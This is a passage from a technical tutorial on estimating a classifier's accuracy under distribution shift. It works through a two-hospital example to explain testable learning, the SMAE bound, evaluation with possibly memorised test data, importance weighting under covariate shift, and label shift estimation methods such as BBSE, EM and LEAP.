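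In the construction for Theorem 1, a small λ forces the labels to nearly match the predictions of some threshold. Suppose f predicts 1 and 0 alternately along the target points. Wherever the threshold lies, f is right on roughly half the points on each side of it, so its accuracy is close to 50%. No method can reliably learn a good classifier here, but f's accuracy is nearly identified. By contrast, the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts 1 on those points could be 0% or 100%.

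### Algorithms that may refuse

An algorithm can test whether the distance is small instead of assuming it, and refuse to go on if it is too large. In testable learning with distribution shift, the algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either accepts and returns a classifier or rejects the target population. In Klivans and colleagues' basic version, one unknown rule from a known class labels both populations, and two requirements must hold with high probability. If the algorithm accepts, its classifier must have a target error of at most ε. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must accept. The second requirement rules out the trivial algorithm that always rejects.

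In the earlier example of odd and even numbers, if a single threshold labels both populations and every odd number has label 0, the threshold can't be higher than 1, so at most one even number has label 1. An algorithm may accept and always predict 0, with a target error of at most 1%. This guarantee depends on the assumption that one rule labels both populations, which makes λ zero. The algorithm tests only the inputs, so it can't test that assumption.

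Without such a rule, inputs outside the source force a procedure to refuse certification. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers procedures that may leave some inputs unanswered but must certify both that they answer at least a given share of the target and that their error rate on those answers is within a given limit. Suppose the procedure must answer at least 90 of every 100 inputs with at most 10% errors, and 30 of the 100 are of a kind that never occurs in the source. At least 20 of its answers then concern unfamiliar inputs. If all of those answers are wrong, the error rate is at least 20/90, or 22%, and the certificate is false. The data would look the same if those answers were all correct, so a procedure that rarely issues false certificates must almost always refuse, however large its samples.

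An older model called PQ learning lets the learner reject individual inputs instead of a whole population. Klivans and colleagues prove that, when nothing restricts the source distribution, an efficient algorithm for either model yields an efficient algorithm for the other. Whenever the algorithm for whole populations rejects, it has detected some difference between source and target inputs. The reduction combines many of these weak signals to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions that consist mostly of target inputs. Because of the equivalence, hardness results for one model also apply to the other. An efficient algorithm for halfspaces that worked for every source distribution would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so efficient methods probably need assumptions about the source inputs. For halfspaces, the learner can avoid this difficulty if it can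 request labels for source inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

### What acceptance certifies when λ is unknown

In practice, no classifier in the class may fit both populations perfectly, so λ is not zero. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a quantity for this case that requires no target labels. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier f is

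SMAE(f) = max over g in H of [rate at which f and g disagree in the target − source error of g]

If it is small, f disagrees with each rival g in the target hardly more often than g is wrong in the source. The table shows the calculation for the hospital's classifier, which follows the flag.

| Rival g | Disagreement with the flag in B | Error of g in A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the flag | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
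| Reverse the flag | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Everyone is ill | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Everyone is healthy | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

The largest difference is 0.20, so SMAE is 0.20. Stavropoulos proves that

target error ≤ SMAE(f) + λ

The proof again uses h*, the classifier with the lowest joint error. The target error of f is at most the target error of h* plus the disagreement between f and h* in the target. By the definition of SMAE, that disagreement is at most the source error of h* plus SMAE. The two errors of h* sum to λ, so the target error of f is at most SMAE + λ. For hospital B, this bound is 0.20 + λ, compared with 0.38 + λ from the classical bound.

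Stavropoulos shows that SMAE equals the largest value of target error minus λ over all ways of labelling the target, so no smaller number would make the bound hold for every labelling. In B, the worst case occurs when every flag is wrong. The target error is then 1, and reversing the flag achieves the lowest joint error, 0.80 from A and 0 from B, so the bound holds with equality.

A classifier can have a low SMAE and still be inaccurate. Suppose hospital A replaced its classifier with a random one that calls 75% of flagged patients and 12.5% of unflagged patients ill, the same proportions as in its records. This lowers SMAE to about 0.11, but the random classifier misclassifies 31% of patients in A, compared with 20% for the one that follows the flag. SMAE measures how much worse f can do than λ allows, and λ may be large.

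Stavropoulos uses SMAE to redefine the accept-or-reject task. An algorithm that accepts must return a classifier whose SMAE is at most ε, which guarantees a target error of at most λ + ε. The earlier guarantee added the class's lowest source error to this bound. If that lowest error is 10% and there is no shift, λ is 20%, so the old guarantee allowed an error of about 30% and the new one allows about 20%.

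The algorithm must still accept whenever the inputs have the same distribution, even if the labels have changed. Suppose B flagged 60% of its scans, as A does, but every label in B were the reverse of what A's records would suggest. A classifier with error e in A would have error 1 − e in B. The two errors would sum to 1 for every classifier, so λ would be 1 and the algorithm would guarantee only a target error of at most 1 + ε. It would meet its requirements even though a classifier with 80% accuracy in A would have 20% in B.

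The administrators need an upper limit on λ from somewhere else to turn acceptance into an accuracy figure. With one-bit scans λ is at least 0.20, so suppose instead that the algorithm used whole scans and a richer class of classifiers. If the administrators had good reason to believe that some classifier in that class is wrong about at most 5% of patients in each hospital, they could conclude that λ for that class is at most 0.10. They would be relying on that belief about B's labels because, as Stavropoulos notes, λ generally cannot be estimated without those labels.

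### When the labelled sample is not fresh

All these bounds start from the source error, which developers measure on labelled examples held out of training. For large models trained on much of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any public test set was excluded from training. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) examines what an evaluator can still learn in that case. In this setting, the labelled examples come from the population of interest, so there is no shift. The evaluator sees the labels and the model's outputs on those examples, but the developer may have trained the model on them.

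An accurate estimate is then possible only if the distribution is concentrated on few inputs. Talwar's proof compares two models that have both memorised the k labelled examples and give the evaluator identical outputs. On all other inputs, one model is always right and the other is always wrong. If every set of k inputs leaves out at least a share u of the population, the two models' accuracies differ by at least u, so no evaluator can guarantee an expected error below u/2. When inputs hardly ever repeat, as with photographs, u is close to 1 and the outputs on the sample provide almost no evidence of accuracy.

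Some populations are concentrated enough on common inputs that a model's accuracy can be estimated from examples it may have memorised. Memorisation does no harm on these inputs, because a model that has memorised the right answer to a common question will also give it in use. If k inputs cover nearly the whole population, roughly k/α² possibly memorised examples are enough to estimate accuracy within a small multiple of α, whereas about 1/α² fresh labelled examples are enough for any distribution. Talwar cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of all word occurrences, and 10,000 words nearly 93%. If a model's inputs were single words with those frequencies, 1,000 possibly memorised examples could not guarantee an estimation error below about 12 percentage points, and 10,000 could not guarantee one below about 3.5.

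Talwar then gives the evaluator fresh unlabelled inputs and lets it query the model on further inputs. This can help, but the evaluator still needs a certain number of labelled examples. Suppose the true labels follow an unknown rule from a known class, and more than one rule in the class fits the labelled examples. The developer can pick one of these rules at random and use it as the model. The model is perfect if that rule is the true one and makes errors otherwise, but further queries only reveal more of the rule the developer picked. The evaluator's error therefore can't shrink to zero, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. In general, settling which rule is true takes a number of labelled examples on the order of the class's VC dimension.

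Checking that the model fits the labelled examples and resembles some rule in the class is not enough either. A model could memorise the true labels of the sample and follow a different rule everywhere else. It would pass both checks and still have a large error.

Talwar's solution uses a self-corrector, a procedure that computes the value of a nearby rule g at any input by querying the model at random inputs. For example, a parity rule labels a string of d bits by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. To find g at an input x, the evaluator flips a random selection of its bits, queries the model on both the altered string and the string that marks the flipped bits, and combines the two predictions. If the model is wrong on 5% of random strings, each combined prediction is wrong at most 10% of the time, and a majority vote over many selections is almost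 always right.

The evaluator then compares g with the labelled examples, and the model with g on fresh unlabelled inputs. The first comparison is reliable even if the developer trained on those examples, because g belongs to a class of limited VC dimension and can't memorise them. For parity rules, about d/α² labelled examples and a similar number of unlabelled inputs are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The estimate may overstate the error by α plus a multiple of the model's distance from the nearest parity rule. The method also requires the input bits to be independent and none to be too biased towards 0 or 1.

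Hospital B has no labelled examples to count towards this minimum. Hospital A's records could count instead only if the same labelling rule applied to patients at both hospitals.

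## When does covariate shift determine target accuracy?

Hospital A's records can replace labels from hospital B if patients with the same scan result are ill equally often at both hospitals. This is the covariate shift assumption, p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x). If overlap also holds, target accuracy has only one possible value, which the administrators can calculate from the data they have.

### The weighted formula

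Target accuracy is Σ_x p_t(x) · p_t(f(x)|x), and the missing part is the second factor. Covariate shift lets us replace it with its source counterpart:

target accuracy = Σ_x p_t(x) · p_s(f(x)|x)

The source data show how often f is right about an input only if that input occurs in the source. This is where overlap enters. It guarantees that p_s(x) is positive wherever p_t(x) is, so we can also multiply and divide each term by p_s(x):

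target accuracy = Σ_x p_s(x) · [p_t(x)/p_s(x)] · p_s(f(x)|x)

The right-hand side is now an average over the source. Write w(x) for the importance weight p_t(x)/p_s(x), and let 1{f(x) = y} equal 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Then

target accuracy = E_s[w(x) · 1{f(x) = y}]

where E_s is the average over the source population.

The two conditions together identify the target conditional for every input that occurs in the target, so they identify the accuracy of every classifier. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) proves the result for general measures of prediction error and stresses that the model need not be correct. It illustrates this with simulated data that satisfy both conditions by design. The outcome follows a curve, and it is harder to predict at large inputs, which are more common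 in the target. In the target, a model of the right form had a mean squared error of 45.8, and a straight line had 66.3. Unweighted estimates from the source data were 22.5 and 34.5. The weighted estimates, averaged over 10,000 runs, matched the target errors of both models.

### The estimate for hospital B

In hospital A, the classifier is right about 75% of flagged patients and 87.5% of unflagged ones. Under covariate shift the same percentages hold in B, where it flags 42% of scans:

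accuracy in B = 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.875 = 82.25%

Weighting A's records gives the same answer. Correctly flagged patients make up 0.45 of A and have weight 0.7, and correctly unflagged patients make up 0.35 and have weight 1.45. The weighted share of correctly classified patients is therefore 0.7 × 0.45 + 1.45 × 0.35 = 82.25%.

The estimate is higher than A's 80% because unflagged scans are more common in B and the classifier is more accurate on them. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature like the flag a "prediction error modifier", meaning that the model's average error differs between the feature's values. If the classifier were equally accurate on flagged and unflagged scans, a change in the flag rate would not affect its overall accuracy under covariate shift.

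### When some target inputs never occur in the source

Suppose a fraction r of target inputs are of kinds that never occur in the source. Covariate shift still determines the accuracy on the rest, A_in, but the accuracy on the new kinds could be anything from 0 to 1, as with the clinic's missing diagnoses. Overall accuracy therefore lies between

(1 − r) · A_in and (1 − r) · A_in + r

This interval has width r, and more data from the same two populations does not shrink it. For example, suppose 10% of B's patients are children, whom A does not treat, and the classifier flags 42% of the adults in B. Its accuracy for adults is 82.25%, so its overall accuracy in B is between 74.0% and 84.0%.

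Clinical trials often have this problem because their eligibility rules exclude some of the patients who will later receive the treatment. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) considers HIV trials that admit only people whose immune cell counts are above or below some level. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues split the average treatment effect into one part for patients like those in the trial and another for everyone else, and the data identify only the first. Even knowing exactly how the effect varies with cell count inside the trial's range would not determine how it varies outside that range. Their method estimates the second part with a mathematical model built from outside knowledge, so the answer depends on that model.

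They also discuss two common alternatives, which are to narrow the question or to drop the feature that causes the trouble. For hospital B, narrowing the question would mean reporting accuracy for adults only. If the administrators instead ignored age, every remaining kind of input would occur in A, and the formula would again give a single number. But they would then be assuming that flagged children are ill as often as flagged adults, and unflagged children as often as unflagged adults. The overlap condition would hold, but they would need the missing information about children to check that the conditional is fixed, and that gap is harder to notice than a lack of overlap.

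### Why overlap is fragile with many features

Recording more about each patient makes a fixed conditional more plausible, since fewer causes of illness go unrecorded. It also makes overlap less plausible, because it becomes easier to tell from a patient's record which hospital they attend. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study this tension for treated and untreated patients in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, and their mathematics applies equally to source and target populations.

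They examine strict overlap, which requires that, for every input, the probability of belonging to either group is at least some fixed η. No classifier can then tell the two groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η, however many features it uses. If a classifier can tell A's patients from B's 99% of the time, η is at most 1%. (Estimating target accuracy requires only half of this condition, since source examples of kinds that never occur in the target simply get weight zero.)

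Strict overlap also limits how much the groups' feature means can differ. For two groups of equal size, η = 10%, and independent features that each have a standard deviation of 1, D'Amour and colleagues' bound on the difference in means, averaged over the features, is about 0.27 with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. Larger differences are possible if the features are strongly correlated. Even a single feature that follows a bell curve in both groups must have the same curve in each, because otherwise the ratio between the two curves grows without limit at the extremes.

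### Weights that exist on paper

Even if every weight is finite, a few source examples may carry most of the total. The usual summary of this problem is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965. For n examples with weights w₁, …, w_n, it is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals n, the number of examples, when all the weights are equal. If it is n/2, the weighted estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one from half as many examples, as *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) explains.

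Suppose A has 1,000 labelled records, of which 600 are flagged and have weight 0.7, and 400 are unflagged and have weight 1.45. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,135, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,135, or 881. Suppose instead that each record contains several independent yes-or-no features, each present in 60% of A's patients and 42% of B's. The weights multiply across features, so the effective sample size falls quickly as features are added. The last column below uses the expected values of the two sums.

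| Number of features | Largest weight | Effective size of 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 881 |
| 10 | 41 | 282 |
| 20 | 1,688 | 79 |
| 50 | 117 million | 2 |

Overlap holds in every row, and the formula would be exact with unlimited data. But with 20 features, an accuracy estimate of about 80% would typically be off by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 unweighted records. With 50 features, the records are almost useless for estimating accuracy. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) finds a similar pattern with a single feature, where the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the source covers a narrower part of the target.

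Kish's formula is only an approximation because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as noted in *balance* (2023), a description of a software package for weighting survey samples. In the two-hospital example, the variance of the weighted average is about 9% lower than the formula implies, because the heavier weights fall on unflagged scans, where the classifier makes fewer errors. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) measures how much the coverage of prediction sets varies from sample to sample under three shifts with the same effective sample size. The variance matched the formula exactly for one shift, but was 12% higher than predicted for another and 27% lower for the third.

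A more serious problem is that the formula uses only the weights of the examples in the sample. Suppose one kind of scan makes up 10% of the target but only one in 10,000 of the source, so its weight is 1,000. A sample of 500 labelled source examples will contain no such scan 95% of the time. When that happens, if the other kinds occur in the same proportions relative to one another in both populations, all the weights in the sample will be equal. The effective sample size will then be 500, the highest possible, even though the estimate contains no information about a tenth of the target.

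### Estimating the weights

Analysts rarely know the two input distributions, so they must also estimate the weights. They often train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into odds. If we pool 1,000 scans from each hospital, 420 of the 1,020 flagged scans come from B. The odds that a flagged scan comes from B are 420 to 600, or 0.7, which is the importance weight. If the samples differ in size, we multiply the odds by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

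*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) uses such weights in an estimator called PAPE, for classifiers that score each input between 0 and 1. PAPE uses the weights to estimate the probability that corresponds to each score in the target, rather than to weight correct predictions directly. Suppose that half of the source patients with a score of 0.8 are young and half are old, and that 90% of the young ones and 70% of the old ones are ill. Overall, 80% of them are ill, which matches the score. If 80% of the target patients with that score are old, then under covariate shift only 74% are ill. PAPE estimates this corrected probability from the weighted source labels, uses it to calculate the probability that each target prediction is right, and averages the results to estimate accuracy.

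With unlimited target inputs, the error of the resulting accuracy estimate is at most the average error of the corrected probabilities in the target. Białek and colleagues also bound how much errors in the weights can add to that average error. An analyst without target labels cannot calculate these bounds, because the true weights and probabilities are unknown.

In experiments on US census data from 2015 to 2018, Białek and colleagues trained classifiers on the first year, used the second as the labelled source, and estimated performance on later batches of 2,000 people. The experiments covered 959 combinations of dataset and classifier, and 36,557 batches. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in units of the random variation expected between batches of 2,000.

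| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Assume source accuracy still holds | 1.62 |
| Corrected scores without importance weights | 1.08 |
| Importance weighting alone | 1.04 |
| PAPE | 0.97 |

Even if accuracy had been stable, using source accuracy as the estimate would have given an error of about 0.8 from chance alone, so PAPE left little room for improvement. Its advantage over plain weighting was small on average but grew when accuracy changed a lot. The data also suited PAPE, because they had few features and the source and target were only one or two years apart. Białek and colleagues warn that PAPE needs more labelled data as the number of features grows, and that it can fail if overlap is missing or the conditional changes. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, a venture-backed company that develops model-monitoring software, so an independent comparison would be useful.

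Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, reweight the source without estimating the full ratio of the two input distributions. They choose some summary statistics of the inputs and find the most even weights that make the source match the target on them. For the two hospitals, matching the flag rate gives the weights 0.7 and 1.45 again. In their experiments, they divide each feature and the model's output into ten bins and match the share of inputs in each bin. They report 30–70% better estimates of target error than earlier methods on tabular data.

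The choice of which statistics to match matters. Amoukou and colleagues give an example where one population has half its inputs at −1 and half at 1, and the other has half at −2 and half at 2. The means match, but a threshold at 1.5 puts all of the first population on one side and splits the second in half. They prove that if the matched statistics can express every disagreement between classifiers in a class, the error of the estimate is at most λ, the joint error on the reweighted source and the target. This bound can be loose. In the two-hospital example under covariate shift, the weighted estimate is exactly right, but λ is 35.5% because even the best one-bit classifier misclassifies 17.75% of patients in each population.

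### What the data can and cannot check

Medical statisticians state the same two conditions for moving a prediction model to a new population. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023), Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh call overlap "positivity" and the fixed conditional "conditional transportability". The second condition means that, among patients with the same characteristics, the outcome is independent of which population they belong to. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that this setting is covariate shift.

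Positivity concerns only inputs, so in principle it can be tested from the data, although this is difficult when there are many features and few patients have identical records. Conditional transportability can't be tested without labels from B, because any scans from B are compatible both with labels that satisfy it and with labels that violate it. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh describe the condition as uncertain and even controversial in many applications, and they calculate how the estimate changes when it fails by specified amounts.

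Outside information can sometimes show that covariate shift does not hold. If it does hold, the share of ill patients in B must be 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.125 = 38.75%, where the first term is the ill patients whom the classifier flags and the second is those it misses. If a disease registry put the share at 20%, the administrators would have to reject the assumption. A figure of 38.75% would not confirm it, since many other target conditionals give the same share.

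The condition often fails because the records omit a cause of the label. Suppose that age affects illness but the administrators use only the flag. In A, half of the flagged patients and half of the unflagged ones are over 70. Among flagged patients, the classifier is correct for 80% of the older ones and 70% of the younger ones, which averages to the earlier figure of 75%. Among unflagged patients, it is correct for 78% of the older ones and 97% of the younger ones, which averages to the earlier 87.5%. If 90% of both groups in B are over 70, the classifier is correct for 79% of flagged patients and 79.9% of unflagged ones. Its accuracy in B is then 79.5%, not the 82.25% estimated by weighting on the flag alone. If both hospitals had recorded age, the administrators could have included it in the weights and obtained the correct figure, even though the classifier ignores age. Steingrimsson,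 Gatsonis and Dahabreh note that the condition may require far more features than the model uses.

Changing the definition of the label has a similar effect. Suppose B also counts early disease, which scans rarely show, so that 80% of its flagged patients are ill but only 65% of its unflagged patients are healthy. Accuracy is then 0.42 × 0.80 + 0.58 × 0.65 = 71.3%. A different measuring device can also break the condition. If B's scanner blurs small shadows, an unflagged patient there is more likely to be ill than an unflagged patient in A.

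Covariate shift may be the wrong assumption even if A and B use the same definition and the same scanner. The assumption implies that the classifier flags 0.315/0.3875, or 81%, of the ill patients in B, compared with 90% in A. This might be true if illness in B tends to be milder. But if B has fewer ill patients and their scans look like those of ill patients in A, the classifier should still flag 90% of them.

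## When does label shift determine target accuracy?

Under label shift, the share of patients who are ill may differ between hospitals A and B, but ill patients' scans look the same in both hospitals, and so do healthy patients' scans. The classifier uses only the scan, so it flags 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy in B, just as it does in A. The only unknown is the share of B's patients who are ill, which the administrators can work out from B's flag rate.

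### Recovering the class proportions

Let q be the share of B's patients who are ill. The flagged patients are 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.42

This gives q = 0.2. The classifier is right about the 90% of ill patients it flags and the 70% of healthy patients it doesn't flag, so

accuracy in B = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74%

The same records and scans gave an accuracy of 82.25% under covariate shift. In an earlier example, we knew that 20% of B's patients were ill, but the accuracy could still be anywhere from 38% to 78%. Label shift reduces that range to one value because it also determines how many of the ill patients the classifier flags.

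The calculation works for any number of classes. Let R_ij be the share of class j's inputs that f labels i in the source, q_j the unknown share of class j in the target, and m_i the share of target inputs that f labels i. Under label shift,

m_i = Σ_j R_ij · q_j

for every i, or m = Rq in matrix form. If the matrix R has an inverse, then q = R⁻¹m. The diagonal entry R_jj is the recall of class j, the share of its inputs that f labels correctly, so

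target accuracy = Σ_j q_j · R_jj

Lipton and colleagues call this way of finding the proportions black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix has an inverse. They solve for the importance weights p_t(y)/p_s(y), which are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for ill patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for healthy ones. Weighting A's correct predictions by these gives 0.4 × 0.45 + 1.6 × 0.35 = 74% again. Epidemiologists used a forerunner of the method in 1966.

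Target accuracy is a weighted average of the recalls, so it can't be lower than the lowest recall, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out. It also can't be higher than the highest recall. The administrators could therefore have known that the accuracy was between 70% and 90% before looking at any scans from B.

The estimate may also affect which classifier they choose. A second classifier that flags 70% of the ill and 10% of the healthy is 80% accurate in A, the same as the first. In B, it would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 86% accurate. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) uses label-free accuracy estimates of this kind to select a model.

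### When the equations have only one solution

The source data must include every class in the target, because the analyst can't otherwise measure the classifier's recall on the missing class. The confusion matrix must also be invertible. With two classes, it is invertible unless the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate.

With more classes, the matrix has no inverse if two of them get the same mix of predictions. Suppose a classifier sorts patients into healthy, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia, but labels 70% of each kind of pneumonia bacterial and 30% viral. We can use its predictions to work out how common pneumonia is, but not what share of the cases is bacterial. The classifier labels 70% of bacterial cases and 30% of viral cases correctly, so its accuracy on pneumonia patients could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

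More detailed outputs can solve this problem. Suppose a classifier gives each scan a high, medium or low score and flags only the high ones. In A, 30% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones score high, so the flag rate is 30% whatever q is. But 50% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have a medium score. If 18% of B's scans have a medium score, then 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18, so q is again 0.2. The classifier's accuracy on B is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%.

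Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, give the general condition. Let z be any summary of the input, such as the predicted label, the score or the whole scan. Under label shift, p_t(z) = Σ_y q_y · p_s(z|y). These equations have only one solution if the distributions p_s(z|y) are linearly independent, which means that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others' (the weights may be negative). To see why, suppose that q and q′ both solve the equations. Subtracting one set from the other gives

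Σ_y (q_y − q′_y) · p_s(z|y) = 0 for every z

Linear independence allows this only if q = q′. When z is the predicted label, the condition is that R has an inverse. (Continuous inputs need a slightly stricter version, because changing a distribution on a set of probability zero should not affect the answer.)

### The likelihood method

Another way to find the proportions is to choose the ones that make the observed target inputs most probable. Saerens and colleagues proposed this in 2002. For weights w_y = q_y/p_s(y), label shift implies that an input x has probability

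Σ_y p_s(x,y) · w_y = p_s(x) · Σ_y p_s(y|x) · w_y

The factor p_s(x) does not depend on the weights, so maximising the likelihood of the target inputs x₁, …, x_m means maximising

Σ_i log [Σ_y p_s(y|x_i) · w_y]

over all non-negative weights for which the shares w_y · p_s(y) sum to one. The analyst therefore needs a classifier that outputs probabilities, but doesn't have to model the scans themselves. The objective is concave, so it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck.

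Saerens and colleagues maximise the likelihood by repeating two steps. They update each input's class probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the class proportions, then average those probabilities over the target to get new proportions. In the two-hospital example, flagged patients start with a 75% probability of illness and unflagged ones with 12.5%. Averaging over B's scans gives 38.75%, which is the share of ill patients under covariate shift but only the first round's estimate under label shift. When fewer patients are ill, a flagged patient is less likely to be ill, so the estimate falls to 32.3% in the second round and 28.4% in the third. It eventually settles at 20%, the same answer as from the matrix.

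The classifier's probabilities must be right for the source. Suppose the classifier reported a 95% chance of illness for flagged scans and 5% for unflagged ones, instead of 75% and 12.5%. The likelihood would then be highest where 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.42, so q would be 41%. Using this value with the correct recalls would give an accuracy of 78% instead of 74%. Garg and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true weights, given unlimited target inputs, if the classifier is calibrated and its outputs meet the linear independence condition. Calibration here means that, among source inputs that receive the same list of class probabilities, each class occurs at its listed rate. The proof does not require the probabilities to equal p_s(y|x) for each input.

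In experiments, the likelihood method had a mean squared error two to ten times lower than black box shift estimation, depending on the size of the shift. When the likelihood method used only the information in the matrix of predicted labels, the two performed about equally well. This suggests that the advantage comes from using the full scores rather than from the likelihood itself. Without calibration, the ranking may reverse, as it did in earlier experiments.

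### How small errors grow

An invertible matrix guarantees a unique answer with unlimited data, but the answer may be very sensitive to sampling error. Write TPR for the recall of ill patients and TNR for the recall of healthy ones. Solving the two-class equation for q and substituting the result into the accuracy formula shows that an error in the flag rate changes the estimated accuracy by that error times

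(TPR − TNR)/(TPR + TNR − 1)

For the hospital's classifier, this multiplier is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. A flag rate estimated from 1,000 of B's scans is typically off by 1.6 percentage points, which adds only about half a point of error to the accuracy estimate.

Now suppose the classifier flags 95% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, so TPR is 0.95 and TNR is 0.10. As the share of ill patients rises from 0% to 100%, accuracy rises from 10% to 95%, but the flag rate rises only from 90% to 95%. The multiplier is therefore 0.85/0.05 = 17. With 1,000 scans and a flag rate of 92%, a typical sampling error of 0.9 points in the flag rate becomes an error of about 15 points in the estimated accuracy.

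The denominator measures how well the predictions separate the two classes, so a small denominator makes q hard to estimate. The numerator determines how much an error in q changes the accuracy estimate. If the recalls are equal, the multiplier is zero, because the accuracy equals their common value whatever the class proportions are. For example, a classifier that correctly labels 55% of ill people and 55% of healthy people gives only a rough estimate of q, but its accuracy is 55% for any q.

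Errors in the source recalls also matter, and in this example they matter more. If the share of healthy patients flagged were one point too high in A's records, the estimated accuracy in B would be about 1.1 points too low. With 500 ill and 500 healthy patients in A's records, that share is typically off by two points. Together with the other sampling errors, this means the 74% estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which collecting more scans from B would barely reduce.

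Lipton and colleagues prove a bound for any number of classes. With n source examples, m target inputs and K classes, the squared error of the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + K · log m / m)

Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of joint source probabilities p_s(f(x),y), and it is zero when the matrix has no inverse. If half the source patients are ill, σ is (TPR + TNR − 1)/2. This gives 0.30 for the hospital's classifier and 0.025 for the one that flags nearly everyone, so with the same weights and sample sizes, the bound on the error is 12 times larger for the second. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the source, so rare classes make the weights harder to estimate even when the classifier makes no mistakes.

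In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) calculate a range for each weight. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the source matrix and every predicted-class frequency, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest weight that fit all the intervals. Under label shift, these ranges have the stated coverage at any sample size. An earlier method carried the intervals through each step of solving the equations, and often combined the upper end of an interval in one step with its lower end in another. In simulations with 200 or more classes, the earlier method's ranges were typically about 1,900 times as wide.

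### Estimating accuracy in practice

Researchers in quantification, the study of how to estimate class proportions in unlabelled data, have applied their methods to accuracy. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2024), in *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*, use linear equations to fill in the whole table of true and predicted labels for the target. They call their method LEAP. For two classes and a flag rate m, it gives

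accuracy = 1 + q(2 · TPR − 1) − m

For hospital B, this is 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.42 = 74%. The full table contains more information.

| Hospital B under label shift | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Healthy | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| All patients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In B, 0.18/0.42 = 43% of the flagged patients are ill, compared with 75% in A. A doctor deciding whether to act on a flag may care more about this drop than about the six-point fall in accuracy.

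LEAP can take q from any method for estimating class proportions. Volpi and colleagues tried the matrix solution and KDEy, a likelihood-based method that uses the full distribution of the classifier's scores. They compared both with DoC, which learns to predict accuracy from the classifier's average confidence. The tests used 29 two-class datasets and, for each, 1,000 samples of 100 inputs with randomly chosen class proportions. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

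| Type of classifier | Assume source accuracy still holds | DoC | LEAP, matrix | LEAP, KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Support vector machine | 17.4 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Neural network | 8.7 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

LEAP with KDEy had the lowest average error for every type of classifier. Some error was unavoidable, because accuracy on 100 inputs varies by a few points by chance. But every method also failed badly on some datasets, even though the samples satisfied label shift by design. For one support vector machine, the matrix version was off by nearly 50 points on average. In preliminary tests on 21 datasets with more than two classes, Volpi and colleagues found no significant difference among the methods, including simply assuming that accuracy is unchanged from the source data.

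Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for estimating class proportions would also give a perfect accuracy estimate. The result does not require label shift, but the method would have to be right for every subset of the target, because B's overall share of ill patients would not be enough to determine accuracy. Applied separately to B's flagged and unflagged patients, the method would give the share of ill patients in each group, and the accuracy follows directly from those shares.

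Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ask how precise an estimate can be when label shift holds. Their theory covers the target average of any fixed function of input and label, which includes accuracy. The estimate has the form

average of b(x) over target inputs + weighted average of [s(x,y) − b(x)] over source examples

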